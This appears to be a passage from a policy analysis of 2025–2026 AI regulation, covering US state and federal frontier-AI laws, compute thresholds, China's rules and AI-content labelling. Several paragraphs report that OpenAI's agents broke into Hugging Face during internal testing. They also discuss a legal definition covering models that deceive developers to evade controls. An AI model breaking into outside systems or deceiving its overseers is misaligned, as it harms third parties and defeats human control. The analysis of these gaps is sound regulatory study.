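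New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026. IAPP's *The new frontier* says the act at first differed greatly from California's law, and the amendment brought it into line. Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The California, New York and Illinois laws share much of their scope and many definitions. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes California's contribution as transparency, New York's as an oversight office combined with incident reporting, and Illinois's as audits. Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois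 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that people can't sue under the law themselves. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $3 million fine is 0.015% of that revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%.

Laws in a few states can affect the whole country, because a developer can't easily run one safety programme for Illinois and another for Ohio. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Other states are considering similar laws, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety plans.

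A published plan lets outsiders check a developer's conduct against its own promises, but the developer can choose to promise little. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi also supports California's approach, but argues that the state needs better ways to evaluate companies' claims and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. California must also settle practical questions, such as how detailed the plans should be and which incident reports need attention first.

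### State laws on particular uses

State laws on uses of AI mostly bind application companies and deployers. Examples include a New York law on disclosing algorithmic pricing and a Nevada law restricting AI in mental healthcare, both of which the R Street Institute, a think tank, considers especially harmful. Such laws usually apply regardless of the underlying model's size, so they cover many products that frontier-model laws miss.

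Colorado's anti-bias law, as signed in 2024, tried to cover more of the chain. It required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Developers had to tell deployers about a system's limits, and deployers had to assess its effects and notify the people it affected. "Developer" included both the maker of a hiring tool and the company that trained a model for hiring. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law before it took effect.

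Other states have moved away from broad laws like this. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that governors vetoed or otherwise derailed earlier bills, including some that would have held developers accountable for bias. State lawmakers have returned with narrower bills on topics such as chatbots for children and employers' use of AI. This fits the evidence that the company fine-tuning a hiring tool and the employer using it can usually do more about the tool's bias than the original model's developer can. But vetoes also reflect lobbying and fears of slowing the industry's growth, so they are weak evidence of which division of duties works best.

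### Compute thresholds as legal triggers

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53. A developer that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations therefore has extra duties under the EU's law but none under SB 53. Such a threshold is useful because a developer can estimate the computation before training starts, when there is no finished model to test.

Better training methods erode these thresholds, as they do the limits on chips. With a yearly *r*-fold fall in the computation a capability needs, the time it takes to drop from California's threshold to the EU's is

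*t* = ln 10 / ln *r*.

That is 3.3 years if *r* is 2, and 2.1 years if *r* is 3. In the second case, a capability that takes just over 10²⁶ operations today could take too few to set off even the EU's automatic trigger in about two years, unless regulators change the threshold.

Lowering the threshold would catch more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes this difficulty and argues for a definition that changes with the technology. The EU partly solves the problem by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold, though this leaves developers less certain about their duties.

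California's revenue condition spares smaller companies the cost of a detailed safety plan. It also makes the law partly a rule about companies, as the Carnegie Endowment's paper on entity-based regulation (2025) recommends. But a developer's revenue is a poor indicator of what its model can do, so a well-funded start-up with few sales could train a dangerous model without having to publish a plan.

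### Three federal bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares how they would do this.

| Proposal | What a developer would need | Who would test the model |
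|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards to meet | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Compliance with government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company |

All three mainly target model developers and differ more in strictness than in the layer they regulate. The SAFE AI Act, however, would also affect other layers. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve or how many resources the developer uses to build them. If those resources included computing power, the government could control a developer's use of chips without imposing a duty on the chipmaker. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

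The July break-in at Hugging Face shows why the proposals' timing matters. A release licence would not have covered it, because OpenAI was still testing the models. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company uses a model internally or releases it. Its liability rule would apply more directly, because Hugging Face was a third party. But most of the draft's measures would start only 18 months after it passed, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

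The FRONTIER Act has changed substantially since its July version, which set duties according to a developer's size and was meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Its Republican co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, as would the other two proposals. By contrast, the June draft by Jay Obernolte and Trahan would have suspended state laws on model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

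The executive branch is already acting on the same layer. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to releases. They also report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before Illinois will require audits.

In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) objects to concentrating on developers. She argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI is just as important, and that developers can't and shouldn't do it alone. Her argument is a good reason not to treat the three bills as a complete AI policy, but it is a weaker objection to the bills themselves, because a hospital, for example, couldn't have contained OpenAI's agents.

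### China's rules

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer services to the public. These companies must use lawful training data, protect users' personal information and prevent their services from producing illegal content. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules do not cover businesses that develop or use a system only internally.

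Offering a service through an API also counts, so a model developer and an application company could both have duties for the same chatbot. This reduces the chance that each will leave the work to the other, but it can make them duplicate checks. China's earlier rules on "deep synthesis" (techniques for generating or altering media) distinguish more clearly between users, companies that offer a service and companies that supply the technology.

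The trigger is public access, so these rules would not cover an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

### Labelling AI-generated content

California's AI Transparency Act mainly aims to help people tell whether an image, video or recording came from AI. The original 2024 law covered only companies that make AI systems. AB 853, an amendment that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 (Center Forward, 2026), extended it to other parts of the supply chain. The table gives the amendment's duties and dates.

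| Who | What they must do | From |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of AI systems with over 1 million monthly users | Add a hidden mark, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
| Sites that host AI systems for download | Not knowingly offer systems that don't add the required marks | 1 January 2027 |
| Online platforms with over 2 million monthly users | Look for marks, show users what they reveal and not knowingly remove them | 1 January 2027 |
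| Makers of cameras, phones and other recording devices | Let users add a mark recording where an image came from, with a hidden mark on by default | 1 January 2028, for new devices |

These duties depend on each other. A mark helps a viewer only if the AI company adds it, the platform keeps it and the platform displays it. If each step works for 90% of AI images, the viewer sees a label on only

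0.9³ ≈ 73%

of them. If the platform removed every mark, the AI company's work would achieve nothing. A law that covered only AI companies would therefore have depended on platforms' goodwill.

Camera makers help with a different problem. Labelling AI images can make unlabelled fakes more convincing. Suppose 20% of the images on a platform are AI-generated and 73% of those are labelled. An unlabelled image then has about a 6% chance of being AI-generated, compared with 20% if nothing were labelled. Viewers might reasonably start to trust unlabelled images, including the fakes. A mark added by the camera gives them evidence that an image is a photograph. But older photographs won't have one, so a missing mark is only weak evidence that an image is fake.

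The law also requires an AI company to make its licensees preserve the system's ability to add marks, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed that ability. This works for a customer that connects through an API. It does much less for an open-weight model, because the developer can't delete copies of the model after cancelling the licence.

R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* says extending the duties to platforms "backfired" and that Newsom asked the legislature to fix the extension, warning of unintended consequences and threats to users' privacy. The privacy concern is reasonable, because information about where an image came from could reveal something about its creator. But the platforms' duties hadn't started, so his warning about the law's design isn't evidence of its effects.

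China and the EU divide the duties for labelling AI content differently. Chinese rules that took effect in September 2025 require AI services to add visible and hidden labels, platforms to check for them, and users to declare AI content when they post it. App stores must check whether apps that generate content have the required labelling. The EU AI Act requires the makers of generative systems to mark their output and deployers to disclose deepfakes, but it has no labelling duty for camera makers. Systems on the EU market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marks.

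### Gaps and overlaps in practice

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California's SB 53 already required developers to report critical safety incidents. But the law counts a loss of control as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there are no reports that the break-in did. The definition also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. So although SB 53 covered the right layer, its definition may have been too narrow to require OpenAI to report the break-in.

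The EU has had to use platform law for a harm that began with an AI tool. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X over its Grok tool in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform. The Commission used the Digital Services Act, which let it act seven months before it could enforce the AI Act's duties on model developers. But the Digital Services Act mainly covers how X manages risks on its service.

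The Omnibus has since given the Commission power to enforce the AI Act against AI systems built into the largest platforms. The Commission can now enforce both laws against these systems, but it may use information obtained under one to enforce the other only if the company agrees. An investigator who learned about a model's faults from a platform case might therefore have to request the same documents again.

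Deployers also face overlapping duties. The AI Act will require a hospital to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, while EU data protection law requires it to keep no more personal data than it needs. Teichmann thinks hospitals can satisfy both, for example by replacing patients' names with codes, but he wants regulators to issue joint guidance. Without it, a hospital could delete the records that an investigator needs to trace a made-up blood test, or keep more patient data than the law allows.

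Britain relies mostly on existing regulators, each of which oversees AI in its own field. This gives hospitals and banks regulators that know their work, but it leaves the model layer without a clear supervisor. In a 2023 policy paper quoted by Teichmann, the government conceded that foundation models were "unlikely to be directly caught by any single regulator". If the same model caused wrong doses in hospitals and bad loan decisions in banks, the medical and financial regulators could each investigate the product in their own field, but neither would have general authority over the model's developer.
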